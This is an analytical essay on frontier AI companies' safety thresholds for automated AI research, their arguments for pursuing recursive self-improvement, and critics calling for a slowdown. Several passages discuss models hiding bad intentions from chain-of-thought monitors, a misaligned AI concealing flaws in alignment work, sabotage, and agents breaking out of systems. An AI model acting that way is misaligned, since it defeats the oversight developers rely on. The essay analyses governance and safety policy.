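The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has two thresholds for machine learning research. A model meets the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google gave no figure for "substantially", which leaves its managers more discretion than Anthropic's have. But it promised to review a safety case before large-scale internal use of such models as well as before their release.

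Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for automated research. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 discussed loss of control, mainly through tests of whether a model lies, but it had no threshold for automated research either. The omission stands out because Musk expects xAI's field to be fully automated by 2027 at the latest.

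| Policy | Threshold | Response | Who decides | If rivals go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all research staff, or automation doubles the pace of progress | Security, monitoring, alignment tests, reports with outside review | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | May continue, except in two situations |
| OpenAI High, April 2025 | Like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Stronger security before deployment | Leadership, on internal advice | May relax requirements, with conditions |
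| OpenAI Critical, April 2025 | Full automation, or a model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Halt until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | Leadership, on internal advice | May relax requirements, with conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Progress substantially faster, or any AI research team fully automated | Safety case before release or large-scale internal use; stronger security | Internal governance bodies | Presents its security levels as a standard for the whole field |
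| Meta, February 2025 | None | None | – | – |
| xAI, August 2025 | None | None | – | – |

### Anthropic's August report and METR's review

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and METR has twice reviewed the part on automated research. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it.

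The August report, which covered Anthropic's models as of July 15, concluded that the pace of progress had not yet doubled, although Anthropic was less confident of this than before. METR saw the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

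METR's main complaint was about the public version, which put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. With the ninefold baseline from Anthropic's example, that is a gain of about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold for a doubling.

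"Less than two" is an accurate description of 1.97, but few readers would guess from it how close Anthropic was to the threshold. "About two, and possibly over" would have been just as accurate and much more informative. Anthropic did think its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. But the dispute is mostly about candor, and on that METR has the stronger case.

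Outsiders cannot check the evidence themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress had roughly doubled by October, but it was published without most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

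Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She was giving a personal view and had not seen the redacted material.

### The declaration of November 10

Anthropic changed its own assessment within about two weeks, in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned in the first filing, on October 26, that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 2, the company added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...".

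A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety assessment of Mythos 5.2 concluding, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covers a single model, while the later statement is about where Anthropic's research is heading. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Benchmark scores reflect faster progress only after the underlying research is finished, so a company that waited for them could recognize the speedup a model generation late.

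A forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and the filing doesn't name the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. Anthropic's forecasts for future models were also among the material it had METR leave out. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The declaration may have appeared in the filing because companies can face lawsuits for leaving serious risks out of a share prospectus.

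The declaration triggered the measures Anthropic had planned for the threshold, including the "eyes on everything" logs and the alignment assessments. It did not require Anthropic to stop or slow down. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. The next full risk report is due by February 2027.

It is not entirely clear whether that report must undergo a full outside review. The plan for the threshold includes outside review. Under the detailed rules, reviewers receive a nearly complete copy and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days, but these rules are compulsory only when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic defines that as a model it has concluded crosses the threshold. In November it had concluded that its overall progress crossed the threshold, but not that any model it named did.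 The Trust could settle this by requesting a review. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power for the August report.

### Looser rules or better ones?

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research several times. Its first policy, in September 2023, had no such threshold and focused instead on autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without people. In October 2024 the company downgraded autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" that would prompt further testing, and added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split the new threshold into one for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and another for AI that could dramatically accelerate progress. OpenAI shifted its focus similarly, from "model autonomy" in its first framework,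 in December 2023, to self-improvement in 2025.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, only thresholds for replacing the entire research staff or doubling progress. This change is the most open to criticism because Anthropic could appear to have raised the threshold as its models approached it.

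The duties became weaker too. In 2024, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, it has committed only to measures it expects to achieve regardless of what its rivals do, and has recommended the rest for the industry as a whole. Under the older approach, meeting a threshold without the required safeguards would have been a reason to hold a model back. When Anthropic met a threshold in November 2026, it no longer had a general duty to hold models back.

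Defenders of Anthropic's policy changes think the company is learning what its own rules should mean. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset people, but argued that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant examined the original rules on autonomy and concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, though it might have chosen a bad test for its warning line. A later Anthropic evaluation report had set that line at a 50% success rate on five tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, which were separate from the tasks that defined the threshold itself.

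Some later edits look like simple clarifications. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, and some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities. The July edit, which excluded steady progress sustained by AI, is harder to see as just a clarification, because it took effect a week before the date that the August report covered. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

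The entry-level threshold also has a partial replacement. Reaching it would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. The current policy addresses those risks as soon as it is plausible that a widely used AI system could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, which could happen well before AI can do an entry-level researcher's job. So the case for refinement is fairly good for the definitions but much weaker for the duties, where Anthropic openly gave up a promise and explained that it could not keep it alone. Anthropic also writes that "it may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with lighter duties attached, but version 3.4 contains none.

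## The companies' case for continuing

Companies offer five arguments for continuing to automate AI research. One is that a company that stops while others continue could leave the world less safe, which is why Anthropic gave up its general promise to hold back inadequately protected models. The other four concern influence over the technology, help with alignment, defense against dangerous AI, and benefits for science and medicine. Company statements often combine these arguments, but they rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

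### Influence over how AI turns out

The argument from influence assumes that the companies building the most capable AI have a lot of influence over how it turns out, and that no company can remain one of them for long without automating its research. If both are true, a careful company that refuses to automate will soon lose that influence, and less careful companies will make the decisions.

Pachocki draws on OpenAI's history. Around 2017, several of its projects kept improving as they got more computing power, so the company sought far more than it had planned for and concentrated on a few lines of research that could use it. OpenAI thought this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. Pachocki now believes much the same about recursive self-improvement (RSI), and calls automated research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". Companies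 can now use chips to run automated researchers as well as to build larger models, and on this view a company that declines to do so will fall behind.

OpenAI's treatment of chains of thought is a good example of the influence a company can have by building frontier models, although Pachocki doesn't present it as one. When OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, it hid the model's written reasoning from users. A company without such a model could only have recommended doing this. OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look presentable to customers, since such training could teach the model to leave out its bad intentions. It also wanted to stop rivals from training their own models on the reasoning.

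But a company that speeds up to keep its influence also pushes its rivals to speed up. If four careful companies all reason this way, they create the race that each hoped to moderate. The second premise is also open to doubt. If Weston and Foerster are right that "co-improvement" is easier to achieve, a company could keep up without aiming for full automation.

### How Pachocki reconciles RSI with slowing down

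Pachocki accepts much of the objection about racing. He steers OpenAI toward recursive self-improvement to keep the company at the frontier, but denies that greatly accelerating research is "the right collective action".

He can hold both views because one is about what OpenAI should do while its rivals carry on, and the other is about what all developers should do together. Similarly, when the front row stands up at a football match, everyone behind has to stand to see the game. They can do so and still wish, without hypocrisy, that everyone would sit, since they would all see just as well.

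Some AI companies might gladly hold back if they could be sure that their rivals would too. Others might keep going for the advantage unless an outside authority stopped them. Pachocki presents OpenAI as the first kind of company, but he also wants outside enforcement. He proposes turning company policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

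Until such rules exist, he favors using two "levers". The first is to steer automated research toward alignment and monitoring, and to find ways to keep people involved. The second is for developers to coordinate on slowing down when they need time to build confidence in those measures. He also says that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. He wants OpenAI to stay at the frontier and press for rules that would bind everyone, but to hold back even before those rules exist if it is no longer confident in safety.

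This position is coherent, but some parts are easier to carry out than others. 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means roughly "We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us", argues that if a company insists on being the fastest and also wants everyone to slow down, it can only put the first aim into practice. That slightly misstates Pachocki's view. He wants OpenAI to be at the frontier, not necessarily the fastest, and he calls racing ahead at all costs "absurd". But OpenAI can direct its own research toward RSI today, while mandatory safety bars depend on legislators, regulators and competitors.

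Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that the call for a slowdown appeared on the same day as OpenAI's figures on how much work its agents were doing. Publishing the figures was consistent with the call, since people outside the company need them to judge how urgent a slowdown is. It is harder to tell what would make OpenAI hold back, because Pachocki says that confidence in safety must limit scaling but doesn't say how much confidence is enough.

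### Automated researchers could work on alignment

OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. This justifies building one only if people would be too slow at alignment research without it, AI that is good at improving models is also good at aligning them, and people can tell whether its alignment work is sound.

In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) say they expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. They also believe that to make enough progress on alignment, OpenAI's researchers will need AI systems to test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives alongside them.

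Pachocki gives another reason to continue in his essay. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalize from their training to new situations, and he thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

He also argues that progress on alignment has usually been tied to progress in AI generally. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind people prefer. Another is monitoring chains of thought, which became possible only when models began to reason in writing. If the next advance also depends on a new kind of model, researchers who stopped building new models might never find it. But human feedback was also key to training the early AI assistants, so a laboratory that sets out to do alignment research may speed up the rest of the field as well.

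Anthropic treats AI help with alignment as possible but does not count on it. It has reported an experiment in which Claude agents ran an alignment project after people chose the problem and the scoring. Google DeepMind also wants to automate alignment research but has not set a deadline.

The obvious objection is that people would be relying on a system they don't yet know how to align to tell them how to align it. 虎嗅网 writes that Pachocki proposes to use something he admits he can't understand to solve the problem of not understanding it. It concedes that scientists have made discoveries with tools they did not understand. But a misaligned AI doing research, unlike a microscope, might have goals that give it a reason to hide a flaw.

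Pachocki proposes proceeding in stages. Developers would direct automated research toward better alignment and monitoring methods, and use the results to build safety cases for more capable systems. For example, a model that people can still supervise might find a better way to monitor its successor. Developers would test that method before relying on it, and the successor would then help improve monitoring for the next model. This avoids trusting a very powerful system at the outset, but it works only if developers' checks keep up with the models' capabilities at every stage. Pachocki warns that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence.

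### Defense against other AI

Pachocki considers the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. The argument assumes that dangerous AI will appear whatever a careful company does, and that people will need AI of comparable ability to stop it.

Pachocki starts with computer security, where he says models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of systems. Agents with this ability could reach all but the most secure infrastructure and do great damage without a physical body. An agent trained to do harm might also go further than its operator intended. He believes there is a "narrow window" to use the best available models to secure critical systems. Later dangers might include engineered pathogens. He wants aligned AI to protect infrastructure, counter rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

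Anthropic has evidence that frontier models can help defenders. In the first weeks of its Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic added that the bottleneck was now patching vulnerabilities, which people could not do fast enough. A smarter model might write better patches, but the organizations that run the software would still have to test and install them. The project is therefore a good argument for giving defenders the best models available, but a weaker one for building the next model sooner.

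Whether faster research helps depends on who gets faster. Suppose attackers are six months' worth of progress behind defenders. If everyone's research doubles in speed, attackers will reach the defenders' current level in three months, and defenders will have half as long to install their patches. If only the defenders speed up, their lead grows. The argument therefore works best for a company that can prevent others from copying its models and methods.

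Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls Pachocki's argument circular because Pachocki would counter the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. But Kahn quotes only part of the sentence. Pachocki wrote of defending against dangers "posed by other AI", and it isn't circular for one company to defend people against another company's system. The argument becomes circular when every developer makes it, because each company's defensive model is "other AI" to everyone else.

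Pachocki replies in part that the need for defense must not become "an excuse for recklessness". He also specifies that the defensive AI must be aligned, so this argument depends on solving alignment. A company that rushed out a defensive AI it could not control would add to the danger.

### Benefits for science and medicine

When Altman announced OpenAI's targets in October 2025, he justified them by their expected benefits. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he called science, and the institutions that spread its benefits, the most important ways life improves. He expected OpenAI's systems to make "small new discoveries" by 2026 and possibly "big ones" by 2028. OpenAI has since added that automated research can lower the cost of advanced AI, so that more people around the world can benefit.

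Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America in the 1920s. By the end of the century, the average lifespan had risen by about 23 years. They attribute this largely to better healthcare, sanitation and living standards, and say electricity made many of these improvements possible or sped them up. Anthropic expects the skills of a system that can do AI research to transfer to the rest of science.

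If that is right, delay also leads to deaths, and anyone who proposes a pause has to count them. For a treatment that would save 100,000 lives a year, each year of delay means 100,000 more deaths.

One weakness in this argument is that many delays in medicine aren't caused by a shortage of intelligence. Anthropic, which hopes for large benefits, concedes that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". If a drug takes ten years to reach patients and AI could do three years' worth of the work instantly, the drug would still take seven years, however clever the AI became. Anthropic replies that AI might also make clinical trials more productive, which would shorten part of the remaining time.

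Another weakness is that medicine may not need RSI. A company could work more on AI for biology or mathematics and less on AI that improves AI. OpenAI has made the opposite choice by ranking mathematics research below RSI. A defender could reply that a better general researcher will eventually be better at everything, including medicine.

The benefits lost to a delay also have to be weighed against the harm it might prevent. Suppose that safe AI would bring a century of benefits at a steady rate, and that losing control would forfeit all of them. Cutting the chance of losing control by one percentage point would then make up for a one-year delay. Someone who gave extra weight to patients alive today would want a larger cut, and a delay that made nobody safer would bring only losses. Pachocki shares the hopes for medicine but does not base his case on them. He writes that most of the focus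 should be on getting through the next few years safely.

### Stopping alone changes little

Favaro and Clark make the clearest case for continuing in Anthropic's essay. They think it would probably be good to slow AI development if this could be done effectively. But they assume that if one company stopped, its rivals would carry on, and those rivals might be less cautious. They write that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing now.

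A useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

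*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, also says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Sekhon, Google DeepMind's strategy chief, added that the benefits would be enormous but that people must build those tools "before we need them".

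Critics can reply that "someone else will do it anyway" would excuse almost anything, and that every company that uses this argument gives the others more reason to use it too. If a company paused and lost its lead, the world would also be less safe only if the new leader were less careful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't each be the most careful of the three, although all of them might reasonably fear the same fourth company. A pause might also slow rivals that learn from the company's work, or make it easier for another company to pause.

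Anthropic says it expects to slow down or pause if others verifiably do. Pachocki goes further and says OpenAI will withhold scaling without waiting for others, though he agrees that this would not be enough.

### Differences between the companies, and the case for a date

OpenAI has used all of these arguments in some form. Anthropic leans most heavily on the futility of stopping alone.

Google DeepMind's leaders have given a more commercial account. 羅 (2026), in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, reports that Kavukcuoglu still described reaching AGI first as Google's long-term goal. Sekhon said in August that the industry's revenues did not yet sustain its capital spending, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. That spending is a bet on RSI, which he compared to steam engines building the next steam engine. These commercial motives help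 explain why a company would pursue RSI, but an investor's need for a return doesn't justify exposing other people to a catastrophe.

Hassabis has paid more attention to the dangers. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said in May that all the leading laboratories were focused on self-improvement, which would speed up research but also carried risks. Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reports that in July Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body based on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. This vetting would not by itself cover a model that a company kept for its own research.

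Musk reportedly thinks his company should be the first to build AI that nobody can control, which is a bleaker version of the argument from influence. But if control is impossible, automated alignment research can't achieve it, and nobody can rely on a defensive AI to keep protecting us. Musk has also shown some sympathy for slowing down. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all backed Amodei's September remarks on the subject. Hassabis thought the details needed work but that the "direction is correct".

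Meta has not made a comparable public case for automating research. Weston and Foerster's proposal comes closest, but they argue for a different kind of automation.

Even if all five arguments succeed, most of them support keeping up with rivals and not finishing by a particular date.

| Argument | Does it justify being at the frontier? | Does it justify setting a date? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Yes, if influence depends on having the best models | No, because rivals set the pace and a company could slow down if they did |
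| Help with alignment | Yes, if the work needs the most capable models | Only if the help must arrive before more dangerous systems do |
| Defense | Yes, if defenders need AI as capable as the attackers' | Only if there is a good estimate of when the threat will arrive |
| Science and medicine | Not necessarily, since another company's models could bring the same benefits | Yes, for an early date, if haste doesn't add too much risk |
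| Stopping alone changes little | Yes, while rivals continue | No, because it gives no reason to go faster than they do |

Altman wanted the public to know what OpenAI was attempting, and a date also helps governments, which can prepare better for 2028 than for "someday". But a forecast would do that just as well. In June, Altman and Pachocki gave something close to one, an "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its researchers.

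A target date also gives staff and managers a reason to hurry as it approaches, which is in tension with Pachocki's view that confidence in safety should set the pace. OpenAI could reduce this tension by making the date conditional and stating what evidence about alignment and monitoring it would need by then. Its general promise to slow or stop unsafe work partly does this, but it has not said which findings would lead it to postpone the automated researcher beyond March 2028.

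## Critics who say the companies should stop

Some critics believe the companies' warnings and conclude that the work should stop, or at least wait. Several have worked on frontier models. Most of these critics want the companies to stop together, but they disagree about which work should stop and for how long.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so it is hard to argue that he was talking up the technology to make money, although he still had a stake in OpenAI.

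Coxon had joined Anthropic only four months earlier, drawn by its reputation for safety. According to Queally (2026), Coxon thought the company's safety work was sincere. But he concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together.

Gonzales (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* that Coxon called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and did not think it was cutting corners on safety. Yet he wrote in his post that "neither company is acting responsibly". The two statements are consistent if he thinks joining the race is irresponsible however careful the company is. He also expected that care to decline, telling Axios that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

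Coxon also argued in his thread that trying to "speedrun" alignment, or solve it in a hurry while models keep improving, would require "extraordinary confidence that no better trajectories exist". He thought a better one existed, because the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more viable. He added that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", an office chat program. Even if the odds were good, the people who stood to lose had not agreed to it.

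Coxon suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic first agree to restrict recursive self-improvement (RSI), with international agreements to follow. He wrote in the thread, which CTech's *Gambling with our lives* also quotes, that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He did not think current AI threatened civilization, and he remained enthusiastic about what AI could do for biology and medicine.

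### Colleagues who share the fear and stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon "is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He said he considered the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence arising from RSI, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

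The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate and that many serious researchers would put it far lower. But the figure is not eccentric. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is stronger evidence than his estimate, because he is very well placed to know whether such a plan exists, while nobody is well placed to know the probability.

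Writing in a personal capacity, Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, described what plan there is, which is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align current AI. This should alarm anyone who wants full RSI to wait until alignment is solved, because AI would have to start shaping its successors before then. Marks also wrote that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones, and that many staff "desperately want to slow down".

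Neither Hubinger nor Marks resigned. Marks said he stayed because he hoped his safety research would make a catastrophe less likely. He and Coxon could hold the same beliefs and still choose differently, because their work affects the risk in different ways. Coxon worked on pre-training, which makes models more capable, so his departure removes a little of the effort he considers dangerous. If Marks left, Anthropic would lose some of its safety research.

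Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had signed the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier". He compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a runaway reaction, each atom that splits causes, on average, more than one other atom to split. An intelligence explosion would require improvements in AI to multiply in the same way.

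Gao's comparison doesn't imply that the work must end for good. A nuclear reactor uses control rods to absorb surplus neutrons, so that each fission triggers about one more on average, and its operators have instruments that show when the reaction is speeding up. AI developers have much poorer instruments and no equivalent of control rods, which is a good reason to go slowly until that changes. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, argued when he quit that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

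### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it independently. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing AI development.

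OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

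The three gave their own account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Each had a different explanation:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. The letter argues that he tried to follow OpenAI's policies for the investigation, which were "being developed in real time".
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. The letter maintains that he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
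- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for its removal. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

All three denied being the source of a press report about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the leak had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

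OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish. Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a clear rule or one that OpenAI clarified only afterwards. Either way, employees will probably talk to outside evaluators less if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. That would be a serious loss, because outsiders learn much of what they know about automated research inside the company from evaluators and staff.

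In the letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" and to protect open discussion of safety. They didn't ask it to stop developing AI. They also asked frontier companies not to make models any harder to monitor while safety depends on monitoring. That would rule out a more capable model that did more of its reasoning without writing it down, but not a larger model whose reasoning developers could read as well as before. In an internal memo, OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarizes other outlets' reporting.

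### How widely researchers share the worry

A year earlier, in August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers, including people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

The researchers broadly expected agents to grow from assistants into autonomous AI developers, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Those at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. Company researchers may know more, because they see unreleased models and internal results. But people who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join such a company. With only 25 interviews, it is hard to separate these explanations or to estimate how common either view is in the field.

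Worry about automation did not lead the researchers to agree on stopping it. They were split over regulatory "red lines" that developers would be forbidden to cross, but almost all favored measures to make companies more transparent. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more of their best coding and research systems for internal use. If they are right, the public could be unaware of the systems that critics most want to stop.

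### What outside critics want

Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, objects most strongly to taking people out of AI research. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), he argues that research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. Thickstun sees only minor gains so far, but Aguirre thinks the companies are now much closer to larger gains, and cites Anthropic's charts of how much research its models do.

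His institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and there is strong public support. This is broader than a ban on full RSI, since a company might reach superintelligence with people still directing the research.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, has studied the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades. Its president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. On that view, a company's caution would make its work little safer. MIRI wants an international agreement that would halt the training of larger models and also restrict research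 into making training more efficient. Without the restriction on research, a company could obey the size limit and still have its existing models look for more efficient ways to use the same chips.

ControlAI, a London campaign group, helped produce *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The plan's proposals include a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems. Taken literally, the ban would cover much of the supervised automation that companies already use.

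PauseAI, an international group of volunteers, has demonstrated outside AI companies' offices, including Google DeepMind's in London in 2025. It wants a pause on training the most powerful general models until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco.

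OpenAI's leaders have since moved somewhat closer to these critics' position. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories jointly cap how intelligent their systems may become and raise the cap only when the safeguards for the next level are ready, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

| Who | What should stop | Until when |
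|---|---|---|
| Coxon | RSI beyond agreed limits; perhaps all gains in capability | Any wider ban would be temporary |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Changes that make frontier models harder to monitor | While safety depends on monitoring |
| Future of Life Institute | Development of superintelligence | Scientific agreement that it is safe, and public support |
| MIRI | Training larger models, and research that would get around the limit | No fixed date |
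| ControlAI | Superintelligence and AI that improves other AI | 20 years for superintelligence |
| PauseAI | Training the most powerful general models | Developers know how to make them safe, under democratic control |
| Altman and Brockman | Going beyond an agreed level of intelligence | Safeguards for the next level are in place |

These demands would have different effects on OpenAI's plan to build an automated researcher by March 2028. A ban limited to full recursive self-improvement would allow the plan if people actually supervised the system. ControlAI's rule would forbid it. MIRI's agreement might let OpenAI keep its current models but not use them for this kind of research.

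### Does believing in the danger oblige a company to stop?

Coxon asked, "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" The companies usually reply that others would continue if they stopped.

Whether that reply works depends partly on whether it can be wrong to do something that someone else would do anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue it more zealously. If only the results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning missed something important, because George is responsible for what he does in a way that he isn't responsible for what his replacement does.

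A company that believes its product might kill everyone has at least as much reason to hesitate as George. It can reply that its work, unlike George's, also has large benefits, but those don't answer Coxon's objection that nobody asked the people at risk. The company could say that those people never agreed to its rivals' gamble either. That is true, but it doesn't justify the company's taking its own gamble without their consent.

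For someone who cares only about results, the reply works only if it gets the probabilities right. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company leads and 20% if a careless one does. If the careful company stays in the race and has an even chance of leading, the overall risk is 15%. If it quits, a careless company leads and the risk is 20%, so it should stay.

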